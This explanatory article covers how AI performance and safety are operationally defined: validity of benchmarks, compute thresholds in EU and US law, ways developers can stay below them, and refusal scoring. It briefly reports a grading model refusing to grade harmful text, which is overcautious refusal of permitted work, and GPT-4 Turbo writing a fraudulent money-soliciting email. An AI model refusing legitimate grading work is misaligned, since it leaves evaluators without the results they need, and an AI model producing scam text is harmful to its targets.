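# Operational definitions of performance and the choice of safety metrics for AI models

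## What an operational definition is, and where performance can be measured

An operational definition states the exact procedure for measuring a term or deciding whether it applies. For instance, 100 degrees Celsius is the temperature water reaches when someone heats it at sea level until it boils. Words such as "performance", "capability" and "safety" need similar definitions when applied to an artificial intelligence (AI) model, because laws and company policies now use them to determine whether a developer may release a model, must restrict it, or must report it to a government. Some procedures measure the computing power used to train the model, while others count the harmful requests it refuses, the hours a skilled person would need for the tasks it completes, or the incidents in which it did damage. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so calling it "safe"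 tells readers little unless they know which procedure the claim is based on.

The idea of an operational definition comes from the American physicist Percy Bridgman, who found many scientific terms too abstract and proposed in the 1920s that a concept means no more than the operations by which scientists measure it. The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens brought the proposal into psychology in 1935, where investigators had to agree on what counted as fear or intelligence before they could repeat one another's experiments. Read strictly, the proposal implies that changing the instrument changes the concept, so a better thermometer would measure a new thing instead of measuring temperature better. Scientists change their instruments all the time and mostly use operational definitions more loosely, as public, repeatable stand-ins for something they take to exist apart from any single test.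 The fit can be loose, as it is for hardness. Engineers press a steel ball, a diamond pyramid or a diamond cone into a metal, and each procedure yields a hardness number. For some materials the scales behave quite differently, and the word "hardness" doesn't determine which of them is right.

### From a vague concept to a number

Political scientists face this difficulty with terms like "democracy", and in 2001 two of them, Robert Adcock and David Collier, set out a four-level scheme for such terms. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts the scheme to generative AI, using text that demeans social groups as its worked example. The first level is the background concept, which covers everything people might mean by demeaning text. Researchers narrow this to a systematized concept, an explicit definition that refers to observable things. They pick particular groups (women, people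 over 40, people with disabilities) and particular patterns of language, such as likening a group to an animal or a disease, and define the extent of demeaning text in an answer as the number of times those patterns occur. They then build the measurement instrument by choosing who will read the answers, writing guidelines for those readers and fixing a rule for adding up their counts. Applying the instrument to a collection of answers yields the measurements, which are the fourth level.

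Choices at every level change the final number. Linguists, members of the groups and cheaper crowdworkers will produce different counts. Answers from ordinary use will give a different total from those provoked by a hostile user, and each collection suits a different purpose. In another of their examples, about models that repeat passages of their training data, someone has to decide whether a copied passage counts at 30 tokens (the word fragments in which a language model handles text) or only at 50.

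Wallach and colleagues criticise AI researchers for tending to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, relied on crowdworkers but gave them only a high-level definition of a stereotype, so the workers had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a factually true generalisation about a group counts as one. If the definition is written down separately from the instrument, a policymaker or a member of an affected group can dispute it without reading the scoring code.

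### Whether the number measures the right thing

Psychologists call the attribute that a test should capture a construct, and the degree to which the test captures that attribute and not something else its construct validity. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in a 1955 paper, quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), that construct validity is at issue whenever someone reads a test as a measure of a quality that has no operational definition. A developer who counts refusals can report that a model refused 97 out of 100 particular requests, but calling the model safe is a claim about a construct and needs a different kind of evidence.

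*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes several kinds of evidence for validity. Content validity concerns whether a test covers the whole construct or just the part that is easy to score. A test of how well a model uses software tools has poor content validity if it records only whether the model's calls to other programs succeeded. Criterion validity concerns agreement with an independent standard. An automated grader has it to the extent that its verdicts match those of human experts who read the same answers. Predictive validity is criterion validity in which the standard is a later outcome, as when a score from before release predicts how the model behaves after release. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that the AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators, uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's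 score on it would not reliably predict how well the model works with larger numbers.

Agreement among graders does not make a measurement valid. If they agree perfectly about a distorted input, they have, as Caban puts it, only agreed on the distortion. Caban also offers a heuristic for tests with several stages, in which the validity of the whole test is at most the product of the validities of its stages. This gives V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃, where the factors stand for generating the tasks, simulating the users and judging the results. Losses of 30, 20 and 25 per cent would leave at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42 of the valid signal. Caban applied the heuristic to five test set-ups, but published data provided no value for the judging factor in any of them.

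Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 conference articles that each introduced a language model benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). Most of the articles (78.2 per cent) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions concerned contested notions such as "harmlessness". Just over half of the articles (53.4 per cent) offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing scores. The review excludes articles published after 2024 and developers' in-house tests, where practice may be better or worse.

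Researchers can check benchmarks that share a label against each other. If two tests both measure bias, a model that ranks high on one should rank high on the other. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight that barely separated the models or depended too much on formatting, and correlated the rankings on the other 48. Benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning or knowledge, mostly ranked the models alike, but benchmarks with the same safety label often did not. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, many of the correlations were near zero or negative.

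Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, can also reflect reasoning ability, yet it is often the only bias result that developers publish with a commercial model. One item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A prejudiced model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks (a difference of 0.15 in average correlation strength, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138.

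Weak correlations between safety benchmarks could reflect faulty measurement, or they could arise because safety has many dimensions that need not move together. The correlations alone cannot distinguish these explanations, and Desai and colleagues do not infer that the benchmarks are badly made. Either way, people who rely on the scores cannot substitute one "bias" figure for another.

### The chain from inputs to end outcomes

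Even a valid test measures performance at one point between a programme's resources and its final effects. People who assess public services have long distinguished these points using a chain, often called a logic model, which Harry Hatry of the Urban Institute, an American research organisation, did much to popularise. Inputs are the resources a programme uses, and outputs are what it delivers. Intermediate outcomes are the resulting changes in what people do or are able to do, and end outcomes are the eventual benefits or harms. In a campaign against smoking, the budget is an input, the advice sessions are outputs, the number of smokers who quit is an intermediate outcome and deaths from lung cancer are the end outcome. Measures further along the chain are closer to what people care about, but are also affected by more causes other than the programme.

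For an AI model, the main input is training compute, the amount of calculation used to make it. "Good performance" is ambiguous here, since a high figure suggests a capable model while a low one may spare the developer a regulator's attention. The outputs are the model's responses, and good performance means correct answers, finished tasks and refusals of harmful requests. The next stage is what users achieve with the model. Good performance here could mean that a programmer finishes sooner or that a would-be poisoner gets no further than before. The last stage is harm, where good performance means that the model has contributed to no deaths, thefts or breakdowns. The result at one stage doesn't determine the result at the next. A model that took little compute to train may still give dangerous answers, a dangerous answer is of little use to someone without a laboratory, and a real gain in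 a criminal's abilities may lead to no crime if the police intervene in time.

A developer's safety work has its own chain of inputs, outputs and outcomes. The inputs are the staff and compute devoted to safety, and good performance means an ample budget. The outputs are the tests that the staff run, and good performance means running many thorough tests early enough to affect the release. An intermediate outcome is a failure prevented, such as when an attack that worked on last month's version no longer works. The end outcome is harm avoided. Nobody can count harms that did not happen, so someone has to estimate how much harm there would have been without the work. A company can therefore truthfully report that it doubled its safety budget and ran thousands of tests without showing whether it prevented any failures or harm.

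The two chains are easy to confuse because the same evaluation is part of both. Running the evaluation is an output of the safety work, while the model's behaviour during it is an output of the model. If a thorough test uncovers dangerous behaviour, the safety team has performed well and the model has performed badly.

Everyday vocabulary mostly refers to the model's outputs, even where the words sound broader.

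| Term | How testers commonly measure it | What a good figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Share of a fixed set of tasks that the model gets right | Whether the tasks resemble real use |
| Capability | Best result after strong elicitation | What the model does for ordinary users |
| Reliability | Share of repeated attempts at the same task that succeed | Success on other kinds of task |
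| Robustness | Loss of score when testers reword the task, change the setting or attack the model | Changes and attacks that nobody tried |
| Safety | Share of harmful requests that the model refuses, or of attacks that fail | Whether the withheld answers would have helped anyone do harm |

The first two rows differ in elicitation, which is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not try very hard, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. Psychologists also use "reliability" to mean the consistency of the test itself.

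### Targets in the English health service

Between 2001 and 2005, the Department of Health published a rating of zero to three stars for each hospital trust in the English National Health Service. A hospital trust is a public body that runs one or more hospitals. The department extended the ratings to ambulance trusts in 2002. Each rating was based on about 50 targets and indicators, and a few key targets counted most. Managers of trusts with no stars faced shaming in the newspapers and could lose their jobs.

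Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, examined what followed. Two of the targets had simple operational definitions. Patients should spend no more than four hours in an accident and emergency department, and ambulances should reach 75 per cent of category A calls (those that may be immediately life-threatening) within eight minutes. Reported performance improved greatly on both. The share of emergency patients who stayed over four hours fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in April to June 2004. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, found that 3 of 32 ambulance trusts met the eight-minute target in 2000–01 and 26 of 31 met it four years later.

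The other countries of the United Kingdom adopted the same ambulance target, some of them later, but without star ratings, and they missed it. England also had shorter waits for planned admissions. By March 2003, official figures showed almost nobody there waiting more than 12 months, compared with 10 per cent of patients on the lists in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland. The pressure to meet the targets seems to explain much of the difference, although one international comparison that Bevan and Hamblin cite also credits large increases in funding.

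Some of the improvement existed only in the records. In a third of ambulance trusts, inspectors found evidence that staff had "corrected" response times to less than eight minutes. A chart of such times has a spike at the limit, where unaltered times would tail off gradually. The share of emergency calls that trusts classed as category A also ranged from under 10 to over 50 per cent. Some hospitals kept patients in queues of ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others, required to give emergency patients a bed within 12 hours, put trolleys in hallways and counted them as "beds". Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96 per cent of emergency patients were seen within four hours, but a survey of patients put the share at 77 per cent.

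More serious harm occurred in care that no target covered. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count towards the target, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years. According to *Space, place and (waiting) time*, a later review of the policy, total hospital activity rose little, and hospitals met waiting-time targets by treating patients who had waited longest ahead of more urgent cases. *Beyond Targets* (Hamblin and Shuker, 2020) discusses evidence that hospitals in New Zealand also gamed an emergency department target similar to England's.

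The government wanted an outcome at the end of the chain, and expected the eight-minute target to save as many as 1,800 lives a year among people under 75 with heart attacks. It measured an output, the speed of the service. Bevan and Hood call this synecdoche, taking a part for the whole. A few priorities, such as waiting times, have good measures, which they call "dials". Others, such as death rates, have only "tin openers", imperfect figures that can be used to start an inquiry but not to settle it. Most clinical quality had no usable data, and one study they cite found no relation between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care, which is a clear failure of criterion validity.

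When a reported figure meets its target, an outsider therefore cannot tell whether all is well, whether unmeasured services have got worse as a result, whether staff have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or whether someone has altered the data. Nobody audited the English figures systematically, and Bevan and Hood concluded that it was unknown how much performance had really improved. Bevan and Hamblin, who are less pessimistic about the same events, argue that a system that gives nobody a reason to game it is unlikely to motivate improvement, so its designers should build in countermeasures against gaming from the start.

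Two general rules describe such cases. Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart drew from British attempts to control inflation through the money supply, is that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more prone it is to corruption and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. The ambulance records fit both laws, because the recorded times differed from the real ones just at the eight-minute mark, where the penalty applied.

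### Four kinds of threshold for AI models

Safety rules for AI models usually rely on a threshold, which is a value or described condition at which some precaution takes effect. The *Issue Brief* on thresholds from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, distinguishes four kinds, each belonging at a different point on the chain.

Some laws contain compute thresholds, which apply to the input. Compute is easy for developers to measure and has so far risen with capability. But better algorithms can make smaller models dangerous, and many large models have only harmless abilities. The Forum therefore recommends using compute only as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely.

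Capability thresholds apply to outputs. The Forum's example is a system that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Developers use these thresholds most often in their own safety frameworks because they consider capability more closely related to harm than compute is, and easier to measure than risk. The thresholds can miss how people will use a system after release. Hospitals gained from high scores under the English targets, but a developer that tests its own model against a capability threshold gains from a low score, which weak elicitation will produce.

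Outcome-based thresholds start from a list of intolerable outcomes, each with scenarios in which someone misuses a model to cause it. Testers then examine whether the model could uniquely enable such a scenario. They therefore measure what a malicious user could achieve with the model, which is one step before the outcome named in the definition.

Risk thresholds limit the estimated likelihood and severity of the final harm, measured, for example, in deaths or economic damage. Aviation regulators set a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, drawing on long records of accidents with well-understood causes. AI has no comparable record, and the Forum considers risk thresholds the most direct kind in principle but hard to put into practice at present. Setting one also requires deciding how much expected harm is acceptable, which the Forum thinks developers, deployers and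 regulators should discuss together.

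## Training compute as a legal trigger

Legislators who want to regulate dangerous AI models have to identify them before anyone has tested them. The European Union and three American states do this by counting the floating-point operations (FLOPs) used in training, each usually one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls under the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models, and one trained with more than 10²⁶ falls under laws in California, New York and Illinois.

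California's law concerns incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than a billion dollars of damage. Training compute is far removed from such incidents, but it has practical advantages as a trigger. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from the Canadian language model developer Cohere, is mostly critical of the approach but grants that outsiders can in principle verify compute and that the figure is available early in a model's life. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that it is not feasible to list precisely the capabilities that make a model general-purpose. Compute combines the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the amount of training data in a single figure, though the Commission calls it an imperfect proxy.

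### What each figure triggers

The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for models with "systemic risk", which it ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it against cyberattack and report serious incidents. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Developers allocate compute in advance, so they may have to notify the Commission before training has finished.

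A provider can contest the presumption by showing, for instance through actual or forecast benchmark scores, that its model is not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safeguards as an argument, because it considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. It can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

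The Commission uses a lower threshold of 10²³ operations to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. The model must also be able to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. Here too, the Commission lets evidence about capability override the compute figure. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, although it meets both conditions.

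California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets two tiers of duties. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Frontier developers must also not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. It must also publish and follow a safety framework, define the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and summarise its risk assessments. The revenue test exempts smaller companies from these additional duties, regardless of how dangerous their models are.

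New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, originally had a different second test from California's. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the law covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models made from them by distillation if the compute for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. In distillation, a developer uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. An amendment signed in March 2026, before the law had taken effect, replaced these tests. The bill text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses California's two figures, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, and its definitions no longer mention distillation.

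Illinois followed in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as largely tracking the California and New York laws. It also requires developers with revenues above $500 million to undergo a yearly audit by an independent third party. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the audits begin in January 2028, and neither California nor New York requires them.

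### Counting the operations

For a standard language model, developers can estimate training compute from two numbers they already know:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² operations.

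The Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many of the largest models are instead mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. The parameters that a token passes through are called active. The rest occupy memory but do no arithmetic for that token, so they add nothing to the compute count. The Commission's more general formula, which multiplies the number of passes through the model by the number of operations in each pass, gives the same result.

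Suppose a model has about 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Each training token takes 6 × 49 × 10⁹ = 2.94 × 10¹¹ operations, so the model reaches the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 34 trillion tokens. It would need about 340 trillion to reach the American threshold. Using all 1 trillion parameters in the formula would give the wrong result that the model crossed the EU threshold after 1.7 trillion tokens.

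Developers can also estimate training compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved in practice. The Commission's example for Nvidia's H100 chip uses a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and assumes 50 per cent utilisation. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 23 days.

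Either method requires a decision about which activities to include. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. In one of its examples, a developer that generates 100 samples of synthetic data (training text written by a model) and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. The Californian and New York laws each cover this in one sentence, which includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

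| Activity | Counts under the EU guidelines? | Counts in California and New York? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Yes | No explicit rule |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | No explicit rule |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | No | No explicit rule |
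| Training a separate model that scores answers during training | No | No explicit rule |
| Safety tests and exploratory experiments | No | No explicit rule |

A developer's own later training adds to the same EU total, because the Commission treats everything after the start of the main run as one model. If someone else modifies the model, they become a provider, with duties of their own, when the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. The Commission made the threshold relative because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute in a larger model.

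The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are likely to reach the limit at present. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A short training run that removed a model's refusals could meet that test by raising the risk considerably, even if it used a tiny fraction of the original compute.

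### How well compute tracks capability

Even Cohere accepts that capability has risen with compute in the past, but there is little public evidence for recent models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, collected records on 62 selected AI systems and found only seven with both a compute estimate and a published figure for the length of task they could complete. Capability rose with compute among those seven, but they are too few to separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms or data.

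Sara Hooker, the best-known critic of compute thresholds, published her case against them in 2024, when she led Cohere's research arm. According to the summary in Cohere's primer, developers can improve a model without a matching increase in compute by cleaning its training data, fine-tuning it, teaching it to reason step by step, giving it tools or changing its architecture. Risk also depends on factors that compute does not measure, such as the contents of the training data and where people use the model. The primer's contrasting example is low birth weight, a medical threshold with a direct and well-documented connection to harm.

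Some of the primer's evidence against compute thresholds is weaker than it looks, because it compares models by size rather than by training compute. The primer cites small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Llama-3 8B (8 billion parameters), which outperforms Falcon 180B (180 billion). But a smaller model can take more compute to train. Among the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters took more compute than one with 3.8 billion (1.3 × 10²³ operations against 7.5 × 10²²), because its developer trained it on about eleven times as many tokens. A small model that beats a larger one is therefore evidence against a compute threshold only if it was trained with no more compute.

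*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If compute requirements kept halving every eight months, then about 27 months after a model was trained with 10²⁶ operations, a developer could match its performance with 10²⁵.

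A company can also train a more capable model with less compute than it used for an earlier one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, a less capable model released earlier that year. This is an outside estimate, since OpenAI did not publish the figures, and Epoch did not expect the decline to last. The example is strong evidence against using compute to rank models, but it matters less for a threshold, which only has to separate models that need examination from models that don't. A threshold can do this even if compute ranks the models above it in the wrong order.

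### Staying under the figure

Distillation is the clearest way to keep most of a model's ability while reporting less compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that distils a large model into a small one need not count the compute used to train the large one. It must count the compute used to generate the training text if it keeps that text private, but this adds little. Generating a trillion tokens with the 49-billion-active-parameter model takes roughly 2 × 49 × 10⁹ × 10¹² ≈ 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the EU threshold. New York's original law would have covered all but the cheapest distilled models. Under the amended law, a company that distils another firm's frontier model has no duties if its own training stays below 10²⁶ operations.

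All of these thresholds also leave out computation at run time, when a developer can let a model reason longer before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best. A model with modest training compute therefore stays below them even if it has a large budget for each answer. Costa notes that tests with a fixed budget for such computation can understate what a system can do, and can even change which system performs better. An earlier New York State Senate print of the RAISE Act required developers to describe how their tests allowed for a model "executed with increased computational resources". The 2026 text does not list this among the things a safety framework must cover.

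The remaining way to stay below a threshold is to choose a favourable method of counting compute. Suppose a model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train and another 2 × 10²⁵ to generate private synthetic data. Under the Commission's rules, its total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. A Californian developer who read "the original training run" narrowly could report 9 × 10²⁵ and stay below the state's threshold. The EU's rules also leave some room, because providers may estimate with a margin of error of 30 per cent. A provider could therefore honestly estimate 9 × 10²⁴ when the true figure is as high as 1.17 × 10²⁵. Providers can also leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, which gives a developer close to the threshold a reason to publish its data.

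Outsiders can rarely check how much compute was used to train a model. In Costa's sample, 19 of the 27 closed systems (those whose developers do not release the model itself) had no public compute estimate, including every closed system released in 2026. Experts disagree about whether any model has crossed the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* says the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current models, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says a handful of models exceed it. The EU obtains a compute figure from providers that notify it, but California does not require developers to publish training compute with each model.

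### Whether compute works as a first filter

The main defence of compute thresholds is that they need only serve as a first filter, the reasoning behind the Frontier Model Forum's advice. This defence comes from Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who published it in 2024, shortly before Hooker's essay. They would use training compute to select models for notification and testing, and use the test results to guide the choice of safeguards. On this view, many of Hooker's examples show only that the filter makes mistakes, which its defenders already concede.

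The defence of the compute threshold as a first filter is convincing when the filter catches harmless models, because later tests will show that they are harmless. It is much less convincing for dangerous models that fall below the threshold, since the filter does not send them for testing. For those models, the defence depends on whether the law provides another way to reach them.

Under the EU's law, the compute threshold is not the only test. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it should be exempt, and the Commission can apply the rules to a model below it. Somebody has to notice the smaller model first, though, because its provider has no duty to announce it.

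In the three states, the compute threshold comes much closer to being the only test. Above 10²⁶ operations, it still works partly as a filter, because large developers must then assess what their models can do. Below it, the laws impose no duty to assess or report anything. A developer that trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and found in its own tests that the model gave expert help with biological weapons, would have no obligation to the state under these laws. California's legislators recognized this gap, writing in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that this may require further legislation.

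A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, many of which will presumably be unremarkable by then. Better algorithms will also allow models below the threshold to do what only those above it can do now. The European Commission can adjust its threshold through secondary legislation. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. It must review the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

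## Refusal scores on safety benchmarks

A common way to score a model's safety is to send it harmful requests and count how many it refuses. Unlike compute thresholds, which select models before anyone has tested them, this method examines a model's outputs. "Safe" then means that the model refuses the requests on a particular list, according to a particular judge. The score depends on the list, the judge and how testers add up the results.

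### From a harmful request to a safety score

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combined five benchmarks into one safety score and applied it to 24 language models. Three consist of harmful requests. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 blunt ones, such as how to make a bomb, AnthropicRedTeam has 38,961 attempts by testers to draw out harmful answers, and HarmBench has several hundred more elaborate requests. XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, and BBQ is the multiple-choice test of social bias.

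HELM Safety combines five benchmarks. It scores BBQ by the share of correct answers. For the other four, two language models (GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B) rate how harmful each answer is, and HELM Safety averages the two ratings and rescales them so that 1 is the safest score. It then averages the results within each benchmark and across all five. Many other benchmarks use a cut-off to turn each rating into a pass or fail, and report the share of passes.

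Judges can fail in ways that make unsafe models score better. Kaiyom and colleagues also tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge, but it often refused to grade harmful text and returned a usable verdict on only 72.8 per cent of one model's answers to HarmBench. Leaving out the ungraded answers would have removed many of the worst ones from the average.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote the 400 text requests in *HarmBench* using the usage policies of four AI companies as a guide to what most people would not want a public model to do. Half are direct requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, and 100 come with supporting material, such as a voter's profile with a request to write her an email alleging election fraud. In the original scoring, a model fails a request if it clearly tries to comply, even if the code it writes does not work. This keeps a model from looking safe just because it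 is incompetent. For copyright requests, however, the model fails only if it reproduces the text.

A refusal also prevents little harm if the user can find the answer elsewhere. One member of the HarmBench team spent ten minutes searching Google for answers to 20 requests from each of three collections. The searcher found answers to 55 per cent of the requests from MaliciousInstruct and 50 per cent of those from AdvBench, two earlier benchmarks, but to none of the HarmBench requests with supporting material.

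Kaiyom and colleagues say that HELM Safety cannot show that a model is safe, because it does not cover every risk. Even a near-perfect result can include a surprising failure. GPT-4 Turbo refused all but one of the requests in SimpleSafetyTests, but it wrote an email persuading strangers to send the user money.

### Whether the score measures one thing

A refusal score seems to describe a single tendency, a model's readiness to refuse harmful requests. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a tendency explains results on HELM Safety. They used the answers of 81 models from the version available in June 2026 and counted an answer as a pass only if both judges gave it a perfect rating.

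On three of the four datasets that involve refusal (SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest), the average pass rate was between 0.92 and 0.94. Almost every model passed almost every item, so these datasets are saturated and are of little use for comparing how often models refuse. Kaiyom and colleagues had already warned of possible saturation in 2024, and AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*, an entry in a Stanford database of benchmarks, now marks that test as saturated. Only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 0.67, still separated the models well enough to analyse. The analysis used 398 of its 400 items.

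Stewart and colleagues used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for examinations. A raw mark treats every question alike. Item response theory instead estimates how able each candidate is, how hard each question is and how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. Here the candidates are AI models and the ability is refusing. The basic version gives the chance of a pass as

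P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b the item's difficulty and a its sharpness. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of an item has a 50 per cent chance of passing. If its ability is two units higher and the sharpness is 1, the chance is 88 per cent.

The method helps distinguish two explanations for uneven results. A model might pass direct requests but fail those with supporting material because the second group is harder, or because the two groups draw on different traits. In the first case, a single ability should predict the answers well once each item's difficulty is known. In the second, the statistical model needs a separate ability for each trait.

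To compare these explanations, Stewart and colleagues fitted each statistical model to four-fifths of the answers and used it to predict the rest. They did this for five random divisions of the data. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the statistical model gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better, and guessing 50 per cent every time gives 0.693. The last column below shows each log-loss as a typical probability, e^(−log-loss).

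| Statistical model | Traits | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 1 | 0.470 | 0.63 |
| All items equally sharp | 1 | 0.330 | 0.72 |
| Basic model plus a minimum chance of passing each item | 1 | 0.322 | 0.72 |
| One trait for each kind of request (direct, with material, copyright) | 3 | 0.258 | 0.77 |
| One trait for each subject, such as cybercrime or harassment | 7 | 0.255 | 0.77 |

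The figure of 0.470 makes the one-trait explanation look weaker than it is. The basic model includes the equally sharp one as a special case, so it should fit the data at least as well. It fits worse even on the answers used for fitting, which suggests that the fitting procedure did not find its best version. Comparing 0.322 with 0.258 is fairer. That gap is smaller, but the three-trait model did better in all five divisions of the data.

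Much of the gap seems to come from the copyright items. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorised the text in training, which has little to do with recognising a dangerous request. In the three-trait model, ability on direct requests correlated at 0.785 with ability on requests with material. Ability on copyright items correlated less strongly with both, at 0.451 for direct requests and 0.603 for requests with material. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, two traits still predicted better than one, but only by 0.278 to 0.293. They do not claim that this small difference shows there are two distinct traits.

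Separate scores for each category matter most when two models have similar totals. Suppose models A and B each pass 268 of the 398 items. A passes all 100 copyright items and 168 of the others, while B passes 60 copyright items and 208 of the others. Both score 0.67, but A has complied with 130 harmful requests outside copyright and B with 90. A buyer worried about cybercrime or weapons would want the separate figures.

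The total is still of some use. The traits are positively correlated, so a model with a much higher total will usually be better on most of them, and Stewart and colleagues accept that a combined score can rank models by overall safety for some purposes. They also don't claim to know the true number of traits, since three and seven traits predict almost equally well. Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern across benchmarks. Estimating a separate trait for each benchmark, instead of a shared one, improved predictions of individual answers nearly three times as much for safety benchmarks with the same label as for capability benchmarks with the same label.

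Combining traits can also create misleading differences between developers. Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall refusal ability and looked for items that one company's models still passed more often. They found 13, but only one remained when they matched the models separately on each of the three kinds of request. Mixing the three kinds may have produced some of the original differences. But the separate abilities were estimated from the same items, so the second matching could also have hidden real differences between the companies.

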